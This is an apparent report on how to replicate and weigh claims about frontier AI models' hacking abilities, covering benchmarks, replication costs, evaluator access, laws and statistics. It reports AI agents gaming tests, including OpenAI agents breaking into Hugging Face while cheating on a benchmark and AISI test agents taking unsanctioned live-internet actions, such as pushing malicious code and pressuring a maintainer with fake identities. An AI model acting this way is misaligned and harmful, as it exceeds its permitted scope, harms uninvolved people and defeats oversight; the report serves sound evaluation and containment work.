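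The headline figure understates what Mythos Preview did. It broke into the target and captured the flag in 226 tasks, but only 157 counted because the rest relied on a flaw other than the intended one. Excluding the rest makes sense when testing whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. On the other hand, *ExploitGym* turned off standard defences for the headline test, and success rates fell substantially when it turned them on.

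### Epoch AI's attempt to reconcile the results

In June 2026, Epoch AI merged the cyber benchmarks it had collected into one index, the Cyber-ECI, which puts models on a common scale even if they took different tests. Epoch then fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and measured how far each new model was above it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

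Epoch gives two reasons why some people had seen no difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. First, they had compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Second, many of the benchmarks available in April were nearly saturated, so neither model could score much higher than the other. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out later and were hard enough to separate them. XBOW's 92% and 88% may also be close because both models were near the maximum score.

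The index depends on some judgement. The *ExploitGym* team told Epoch that only 60% to 70% of the benchmark's flaws could be fully exploited, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum score. This raises Mythos Preview's score for its 157 successes from 17% to 27%. Epoch found that any maximum of at least 50% gives similar results.

A bigger weakness is that much of the improvement comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SCONE-bench, all of which Anthropic ran, and from AISI's ranges. AISI's results agree with the others in direction, since the newer checkpoint finished both ranges and GPT-5.5 finished only one. But the seven-month estimate still depends heavily on runs that no outsider controlled.

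Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. It judged them all very good at this, and thought the new model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. That fits AISLE's and Vidoc's results, and Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6. That model had reported 112 flaws to Firefox, all of them real, but then struggled to exploit such flaws.

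Anthropic's forecast of six to 18 months came into doubt within weeks, when GPT-5.5 roughly matched the early checkpoint on AISI's tests. But Epoch found GPT-5.5 well behind the April version at building exploits, so GPT-5.5's release alone doesn't refute the forecast.

### Each claim and its tests

| Claim | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws in large codebases | Curl's maintainers, reported by Epoch AI (conceptual) | One minor flaw, four false alarms | Weak evidence against a large advance, since few flaws may have been left |
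| Finds flaws and proves they are real | Ziegler for XBOW (conceptual) | 42% fewer misses than Opus 4.6 | Supported for known flaws in web applications |
| Builds working exploits | *ExploitGym* (conceptual, run by Anthropic) | 157 successes, against 15 for Opus 4.6 | Well supported with standard defences off |
| Attacks networks | AISI (conceptual) | Newer checkpoint finished the two ranges in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts | Supported for small networks without defenders |
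| Other models can't recognise the same flaws | Fort for AISLE (same flaw, other models) | Eight of eight found the FreeBSD flaw when shown the function | Refuted for recognising a flaw, not tested for searching |
| Other models can't find the same flaws | Vidoc Security (same flaws, other models) | Opus 4.6 identified three of five and GPT-5.4 two of five, given the right file | Partly refuted, with false alarms uncounted |
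| Ahead of other models at building exploits | Epoch AI's index (combined evidence) | Seven months ahead of trend, against three for GPT-5.5 | Supported, though largely by tests that Anthropic ran itself |

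## Arrange for a dangerous-capability claim to be repeated

Outsiders would have needed Anthropic's help to directly replicate its Firefox result for Mythos Preview. The same is true of most claims that a model has a dangerous capability, so someone has to arrange the replication before the developer withdraws or replaces the model.

### What the original tester hands over

A second tester needs enough material to run the same test and, if the result differs, to work out why. After consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests. The standard covers chemical and biological tests, but they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The table compares what a second tester needs with STREAM's summary checklist.

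| Material | What a second tester can do with it | In STREAM's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Ask for the same checkpoint | Yes |
| Safeguards active during the test | Ask for the same safeguards, or for none | Yes |
| Scaffold code | Run the model under the same conditions | Only a description of the elicitation |
| Limits on tokens, time and money | Give the model the same chance of success | Not listed separately |
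| Tasks and grader | Rerun the test and look for faults | Number and type of tasks, one example, and a description of the grading |
| Outcome of every attempt | Compare results task by task | Only summary scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Excluded attempts, with reasons | Recalculate the score with them included | No |
| Transcripts | Check that the successes were real | Only one example response |

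A developer could therefore follow the whole checklist and still leave outsiders unable to repeat the test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not be enough if the model, scaffold or tasks are private. They designed STREAM to help readers judge a test, which requires less information than repeating it.

STREAM also asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. A second tester should get these answers before starting. Otherwise the developer can respond to an unwelcome result by saying the claim meant something else.

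Developers can't always publish cyber transcripts, because they may contain working attacks on software that hasn't been fixed yet. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. For the test to be repeated, the third party also needs permission to run it or to pass the material to someone who can.

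### How much to repeat

A repeat can be anything from a second reading of the records to an entirely new test. Changing more of the test can expose more kinds of error but also makes a different result harder to explain. The costs below come from tests described earlier.

| Level | Errors it can expose | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade the stored transcripts | Cheating, grading mistakes, unjustified exclusions | Mostly the readers' time |
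| Rerun the same tasks in the same setup | A lucky score, selective reporting, undisclosed help | $1,255 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and $25,083 for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench |
| Run new tasks in the same setup | Memorized answers, tasks that happened to suit the model | About $3,500 for five attempts at each of 70 tasks at AISI's average cost, plus the cost of writing them |
| Build a new setup | A scaffold that held the model back, a mistake in the method | About $70,000 for the Lyptus extension of Peters's study |

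It makes sense to regrade first, because there is no point in rerunning a test whose successes were false. But regrading can't reveal attempts that the original tester never handed over, and long transcripts are hard to read in full. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Investigators from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had six days on site and had AI agents do much of the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator's complaint that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". A second grader who relies on AI agents should also have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

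Rerunning short puzzles can cost very little. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused puzzles that their employer, the research institute RAND, had earlier given to people with AI chatbots from August 2025. Those participants had almost never solved the harder puzzles, even with eight hours to work. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, solved each puzzle in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. This doesn't contradict the first study, because the models, the scaffold and the people's role had all changed.

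One of the models also used progress that another model had made earlier. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired. It also means that at least one run didn't begin with a clean target, so the time and cost figures may be slightly too low.

The second tester should also decide beforehand how many attempts to make and what result would contradict the claim. For example, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished AISI's range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the second tester also made ten attempts, only ten failures would differ significantly from AISI's result, because even one success would give a p-value of about 0.06 on Fisher's exact test. With 30 attempts, six or fewer successes would differ significantly. Thirty attempts would come to about $5,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

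Repeating a test of whether a model can find unknown flaws usually requires new tasks. Irregular points out that once somebody has disclosed a flaw, finding it again is no longer an uncontaminated test. Freezing the software doesn't solve this, because information about how to attack it continues to spread. The same tasks can be reused with the original checkpoint if its training ended before the disclosure and it has no internet access.

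Repeating a test with a new setup can reveal a mistake that affects the whole original test, as happened when Google retested Meta's tasks. Running a few of the original tasks in both scaffolds first takes little work and shows whether the new one is just worse.

### Open tasks and private tasks

Anyone can inspect and rerun published tasks, but developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. Private tasks stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders have to trust that the tasks are fair and that the tester graded them properly.

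Canada's AI safety institute has argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method. According to AISI, it would still withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets, to prevent misuse and contamination. That is reasonable, but outsiders still can't check the withheld tasks. There are three workable compromises.

A tester can create a held-out set by writing 80 tasks, choosing 40 at random to publish and keeping the rest private. Outsiders can check the quality of the public half, and a much higher score on that half than on the private half suggests that the model memorized the tasks. But in the earlier 40-task example, a gap of up to about 18 points between two such sets could be luck, even with five attempts at each task. The tester can also run an older model whose training ended before the tasks came out. If it shows the same gap, the public half is probably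 just easier.

The tester can publish a hash of the private tasks at the start and the tasks themselves once they are no longer useful. Outsiders can then check old scores and confirm that nobody changed the tasks. Running private tasks on a hosted model sends them to the developer's servers, so the tester needs the developer to agree not to train on them.

**A second trusted tester.** One institute can give its private tasks, scaffold and records to another, which picks a random sample of attempts to rerun so that the first can't leave out doubtful ones. The governments' joint exercise showed that several institutes can follow one test plan, though its tasks were public. Both institutes may still depend on the same developer for the model, in which case neither can be sure it received the right checkpoint.

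**Access for vetted researchers.** Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted in July that developers' programmes for approved users controlled access to the strongest hacking abilities then available. Developers decide whom to approve. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, and cites calls for a safe harbour that would legally protect such research. Without one, a researcher whose repeat test contradicts a developer's claim may be unable to run another. Letting an independent body approve researchers and hear appeals would reduce that risk.

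### Keeping the test contained

Repeating a hacking test can put uninvolved people at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges in July 2026, with seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

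Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts can't give a reliable rate for either model because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, to see what the models could do at their best. The agents had not broken out of the test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

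The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until the 28th. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It has since announced several changes:

- Cyber ranges will have finer controls on network traffic, and testers must justify any internet access.
- Monitoring software will watch runs as they happen and be able to block actions outside the task.
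- Extra checks will confirm that each task has correct instructions and that a model can solve it by the intended route.
- Test designs will assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and will limit the possible damage in advance.

AISI is also checking past tests for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR, although the two organisations had not settled its scope when AISI published the report.

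Most lone researchers have no security team to notice such activity or to help the people affected. AISI also had to work with GitHub, the code-sharing site, to remove what the agents left behind. Cutting off the internet blocks the route these agents took, but a strong model may get around that. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models used at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems in the Hugging Face attack. A lone researcher is unlikely to build a more secure environment than OpenAI's.

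The risk is probably lower with released models. AISI notes that the configurations it tested aren't on sale and that it has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. A lone researcher can reasonably regrade transcripts and rerun short offline puzzles on a released model with its safeguards on. For cyber ranges and models without safeguards, it is safer to find an organisation that can monitor the runs live. The researcher can still choose the tasks, fix the number of attempts beforehand and read the transcripts afterwards.

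### What developers have promised

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. It gives outsiders access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, whereas most earlier outside tests gave them only a connection to the model. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

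Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

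Other evaluators have weaker terms. Those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for work that includes testing models. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

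OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering four organisations. None of their projects is a repeat of a cyber-capability test:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
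- METR will examine alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project would be narrower than METR had proposed.

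Neither company has promised that an outsider will repeat its cyber tests. METR's access at Anthropic might allow METR to repeat them there, but it would have to choose to spend its time on that.

### What the law requires

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys American laws and bills on outside evaluation. The table lists the most relevant ones alongside the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

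| Measure | Status | What it provides for | Must anyone repeat a cyber test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | As a rule, independent outsiders evaluate the model | No, but outsiders must run tests of their own |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026, with audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | No, a review of documents could be enough |
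| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | State approval of organisations that verify AI systems | No, developers don't have to use them |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Assessments every six months by licensed organisations | Not yet law |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a repeat. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators "conduct model evaluations", so reading the developer's report isn't enough. But the evaluators can choose different tasks, which would make the result a conceptual replication at best. The code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes access levels to fill this gap.

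In Illinois, the audit covers compliance with the section of the law that requires the audit. That section also requires developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer promised in its framework to have an outside party repeat its cyber tests, an auditor could check that this had happened. A developer that made no such promise could pass the audit without a repeat.

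Developers promise little in their current frameworks. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to outside evaluation "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy 50% for third-party replication, because the company promised to publish key materials but did not require anyone to replicate the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confirming developers' claims as one purpose of outside assessment, but only "where appropriate".

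### How much access a repeat needs

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Assessments also take staff time and may uncover problems that expose the company to legal claims. Evaluators can also have security problems. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and one in which they probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

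OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Evaluators reply that narrow access keeps them from finding problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from wider access, but its argument about timing is sound. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees.

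Charnock and colleagues suggest preventing leaks by supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before they join a competitor. They point out that inspectors already work inside nuclear plants and banks. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions.

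Repeating a cyber test requires much less access than these wider investigations. The second tester needs the right checkpoint, the scaffold and the records of the original attempts, but not the training code or the staff's messages. Trade secrets are therefore a weak reason for a developer to refuse access, though security is a better one, because anyone who stole access to a model without safeguards would have a powerful hacking tool.

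The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the model on its own machines and letting the second tester work there under supervision. The repeat would be independent only if the second tester chose the tasks and the number of attempts, kept a copy of every result and was free to publish the score. The tester would also need the right to report any limits on their work, which Apollo Research already has in its agreement with OpenAI.

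## Decide how much weight a result deserves

A verified success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that it didn't do the task in that setup. A lone researcher's success can therefore deserve as much weight as an institute's if the researcher publishes a working exploit and the exact software it runs on, because other people can then replay it. The same researcher's ranking of five models deserves little weight, because it depends on the failures as much as on the successes. Peters's ranking, for example, put o4-mini ahead of two larger models, probably by luck.

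All this assumes that somebody has checked that the success was genuine. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, once discovered that agents had found the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What it asserts | What supports it | Weight of one person's careful study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can do this | One verified success | High |
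| Level | The model succeeds this often | Many tasks, repeated attempts and a suitable setup | Moderate |
| Ranking | This model is better than that one | The same tasks for both, in more than one setup | Low, unless the gap is very large |
| Trend | Models are improving at this rate | Comparable tests of several generations | Very low until someone else finds the same |

One test can establish that a model is able to do something while leaving other claims about it open. In the joint British and American assessment that NIST published, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, the 32-step range, in one of ten attempts. That shows the model can attack a small, undefended network by itself once it has access. It is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 40%.

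A model's score can also change when the same institution repeats a test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment, two weeks later, reports 24%. The standard error is probably too small, because it matches a calculation that treats all 1,968 chances to score (41 flaws × 16 stages × 3 attempts) as independent.

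Rankings are unreliable when models score close together or the test setup disadvantages some of them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited ten models on eight sets of cybersecurity questions, which test knowledge and analysis rather than hacking. When the team standardised the prompts, output limits and grading, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one set. Moves that large almost always went in the same direction when the team resampled the questions, so luck in the choice of questions doesn't explain them. One set limited answers to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected limits that low. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because the grading counted stray letters in the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

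A study of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga (2026), which Starace cites, is more encouraging. Changing the scaffold made models' exact scores harder to predict, but their ranking stayed stable.

ExploitBench partly fits this. When CAISI reran the test with its own software, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Lee and Brumley's figures for the runner with nudges come to 62% and 28%. Mythos Preview leads by about 17 points in CAISI's run and 34 in Lee and Brumley's. But on CAISI's set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 was ahead, with 70.5% against 65.6%. These results support the claim that Mythos Preview is better at building browser exploits, but not that it is better at hacking in general. *Position*, a conference paper on claims to be the state of the art, makes the related point that a slightly higher average doesn't show that a model does better on most tasks.

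The ranking of Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 has better support. Kimi K3 led on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* ranked the two models the same way on different tasks.

Claims about trends need the most evidence, because the older measurements have to be right as well. For example, the best open models now lag closed ones by four to seven months, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The present gap has independent support, because CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released four months earlier. There is much less support for the claim that the gap has narrowed, because the 2025 figures come from AISI's internal tests and the two ranges overlap.

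A series of impressive discoveries doesn't establish a trend either. Irregular argues that one-off finds in real software are hard to reproduce and to compare between models. It offers its own benchmark as the solution, but the argument holds without it.

### Combining a result with earlier expectations

For a level claim, a reader can combine the new score with what they expected beforehand. Each number gets a weight of one over its variance, the square of its error. If x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers and v₁ and v₂ their variances, the combined estimate is

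(x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

and its error is 1/√(1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

All the numbers in this example are assumed. Earlier models lead you to expect a score of 50, give or take 10. One person then reports 70 on 40 tasks, with a single attempt at each. The chance error is √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or 7.2 points. The setup may have pushed the score up or down by another 10 points or so. Independent errors add as squares, so the variance of the result is 7.2² + 10², or about 152, while the variance of your expectation is 100. The combined estimate is

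(50/100 + 70/152) / (1/100 + 1/152) ≈ 58

A score 20 points above expectations has moved the estimate by only eight. The table shows what happens if further tests also give 70.

| Evidence | Error of the evidence | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks in one setup | 12.3 | 57.9 ± 7.8 |
| 40 more tasks in the same setup | 11.2 | 58.8 ± 7.5 |
| Unlimited tasks in the same setup | 10.0 | 60.0 ± 7.1 |
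| 40 tasks in each of two setups | 8.7 | 61.3 ± 6.6 |

Running more tasks in the same setup reduces only random error. If the grader was too generous with the first batch, it was probably too generous with the second. Forty tasks in a second setup are more informative than forty more in the first, because the two setups' errors may partly cancel out. A researcher who can run one more batch should change the scaffold and the grader or, better, ask someone else to build them.

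The 10 points are a reasonable guess. GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher on CAISI's version of ExploitBench than on Lee and Brumley's. The security company depthfirst claims a larger effect in *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, the highest score in earlier evaluations was about 28%, and depthfirst says its own system reached 53%.

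The estimate also depends heavily on what you expected beforehand. If you had expected 50, give or take 20, the first result alone would have moved the estimate to about 64. It's best to write your expectation down before seeing the score, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that gives a convenient answer.

The formula assumes that a test is equally likely to overstate or understate a model's ability. In practice, tests run in good faith understate it more often, so a low score should lower the estimate by less than the formula does. The formula also doesn't suit claims that a model can do something at all. If a model has verifiably broken into a hardened browser, that should count as a full success, even if it seemed unlikely beforehand.

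Above all, the calculation leaves out errors that every tester shares. CyberGym's grader passes an input if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked which flaw had caused each crash in a complete run by GLM-5.3. They concluded that in 89 of 1,286 passes the model had triggered a different flaw, which the repaired version also fixed. In another ten, the evidence was insufficient. Counting only passes confirmed to trigger the intended flaw lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. They also found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks. In 205 of those, the repaired version still contained a flaw that fitted the task's description, so the grader could reject an input that did what the task asked.

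Language models did much of this checking, and nobody has yet independently confirmed the verdicts on the crashes. But if the verdicts are right, ten teams using CyberGym's standard grader could agree closely and all be wrong by several points. In the example above, if half of the setup variance is common to all testers, the second setup brings the estimate to 60 instead of 61. If an unlimited number of testers all reported 70, the estimate would level off at about 63, whereas it would reach 70 if their errors were fully independent.

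### Selection of striking results

Suppose 20 people each test a different model, all the models are equally good, and only the highest score gets shared. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. With the 12.3-point standard error from the example, the excess is 23 points, so a widely shared score of 70 could come from a group of models whose true score is 47. This can happen even if nobody cheated and the person with the top score worked as carefully as the others. The average excess is 1.2 standard errors with five testers and 2.5 with 100. The same thing happens when one person tries 20 prompts and reports the best result.

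Retesting the top-scoring model removes this bias only if the new score replaces the old one, because averaging the two keeps half of the bias.

Selective reporting does less harm to claims that a model can do something at all, because a real success stays real however many other people failed. But more tests also produce more false successes. If each of 20 independent tests has a 2% chance of producing an unnoticed false success, there is a 33% chance of at least one.

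Developers can choose which benchmarks to report, as well as which scores. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it was about level with American models released two months before it. On CAISI's suite, which included private tests, it was about level with one released eight months before it. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it couldn't drop tests after seeing the results. On the suite's one cyber test, DeepSeek's estimated score was 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test, so the company doesn't seem to have misreported that result. The choice of tests probably explains much of the six-month difference.

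The scores a launch report gives for rival models need checking too. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22, the developer had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. The developer had rerun the rival models in one setup in only eight.

### What the tester stands to gain

A developer can gain from an alarming figure, which makes its model look powerful, or from a reassuring one, which makes a release easier to defend. Alarm also helps security vendors sell protection, but a vendor whose product can run on cheap models, such as AISLE, benefits if an expensive model looks unremarkable. Lone researchers may have nothing to sell, but they get attention, and perhaps a grant or a job, mostly from surprising results.

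No study seems to compare developers' own cyber scores with outsiders' scores across many models, partly because few such pairs exist. Z.ai, for example, published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2. Even on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found results from both the developer and an outsider for only 12 of 401 models.

The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is a single pair of scores. Mythos Preview scored 62% on ExploitBench when Anthropic ran the test and 57% when CAISI did. That five-point gap could arise without bias, since the two independent measurements of GPT-5.5 differ by 13 points.

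Outside cybersecurity, the evidence is mixed. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from a research fellowship in AI safety, compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' figures were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly. Donahue explains in *About This Project* that the comparison is the work of one fellow. He used language models to match the names of models and tests between databases, and his own audit identified 27 problems with the method. SPAR's *How We Built This* presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

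Epoch AI compared scores for eight developers' best models on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, and found no significant difference for any model. Each comparison had a standard error of two to three points, so a five-point gap in a single model could easily have gone unnoticed. Averaging across models gives a more precise estimate. For the seven models whose developers had published a score, those scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, give or take about two, so a five-point bias on this test is unlikely.

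Both findings could be correct. Multiple-choice questions leave a developer few decisions about the setup, while some of SPAR's other benchmarks may leave many. Cyber tests leave more than most, so larger gaps would not be surprising and wouldn't necessarily mean anyone had been dishonest. In an older case from mathematics, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could answer 25% of the questions in the FrontierMath set, and Epoch AI later measured 10%. According to *Nobody's Perfect*, Epoch concluded that OpenAI had used a different version of the model.

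Outside testers have their own interests. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that critics faulted Epoch for disclosing OpenAI's funding only after OpenAI announced o3. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that third parties should run every benchmark in a model's launch report and that no tester should depend on a single funder. This would make it harder to choose favourable setups, but someone would still have to choose the benchmarks.

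An incentive is a reason to check for a particular error, but it doesn't prove the error is there. When a company that sells protection publishes an alarming figure, the first things to check for are false successes and unrealistic targets. For a reassuring figure from a developer about to release a model, they are small budgets, weak scaffolds and refusals counted as failures. The "90% Improvement" in depthfirst's title is accurate for a rise from 28% to 53%, but it sounds much larger than 25 percentage points. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out after depthfirst's test, reportedly scored 50%, so a buyer should ask how much depthfirst's system adds to a current model.

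### Acting before anyone has repeated the test

Independent checks of new models arrive weeks or months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), so people often have to decide whether to act on a single unrepeated result.

The argument for acting early is that a missed danger can do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them. AISI concludes from the gap of four to seven months that defenders have only a short time to prepare before current abilities become available without the same safeguards. A replication that takes three months could use up most of that time.

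There are also serious reasons for restraint in acting on a result. Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders, emergency work takes security staff away from known problems, and people may ignore a real alarm after several false ones. SPAR found that estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI ranged from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the method. It warns that basing export controls on one estimate could have unintended consequences.

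Much of the disagreement is about costs. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, M the cost of ignoring a true claim and F the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is cheaper on average if

p > F/(F + M)

If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the claim is more than 10% likely to be true. If the two would be equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the danger is bad enough, almost any rumour would justify almost any measure, which is the weakness of a purely precautionary approach. The remedy is to estimate the harm of a false alarm separately for each measure, because some precautions do very little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary.

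One credible report is enough reason to install overdue security updates, which are useful even if the report's claim turns out to be false. Delaying an open-weight release for a few weeks while a second team repeats the test also does little harm compared with a mistaken release, which nobody can reverse. A permanent restriction or a new law does much more harm if the claim is wrong, and can usually wait for a result from a different setup. Temporary measures should have an end date, and whoever imposes them should say in advance what result would lead them to lift the measures sooner.

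### An order of checks

1. **State the claim in one sentence.** Decide whether it concerns existence, level, ranking or trend, and write down what you expected before looking at the score.
2. **Trace the figure to whoever ran the model.** Ten articles about one measurement count as one measurement.
3. **Identify the checkpoint and its safeguards.** If refusals may have counted as failures, don't treat a low score as evidence of inability.
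4. **Verify the successes.** Look for a replayed exploit or a transcript that somebody has read. Without either, treat even an existence claim as provisional.
5. **Examine the failures.** Check the tools, the budget and how the attempts ended. If those details are missing, treat the score as a lower bound.
6. **Work out the margin of error from the number of tasks.** Don't rank models whose scores differ by less than chance could explain.
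7. **Ask what else the tester tried.** If you don't know how many models, prompts or benchmarks there were, give a striking score less weight until someone runs a fresh test.
8. **Consider who gains.** Look first for the errors that would suit the tester.
9. **Look for a second setup.** Check whether the two results share tasks, a grader or a source of access to the model.
10. **Combine the evidence.** For a level, weight the score against your expectation, and see how far the answer moves if you double the setup error.
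11. **Choose an action you could afford to be wrong about.** Set a date to review it, and arrange a replication before then.
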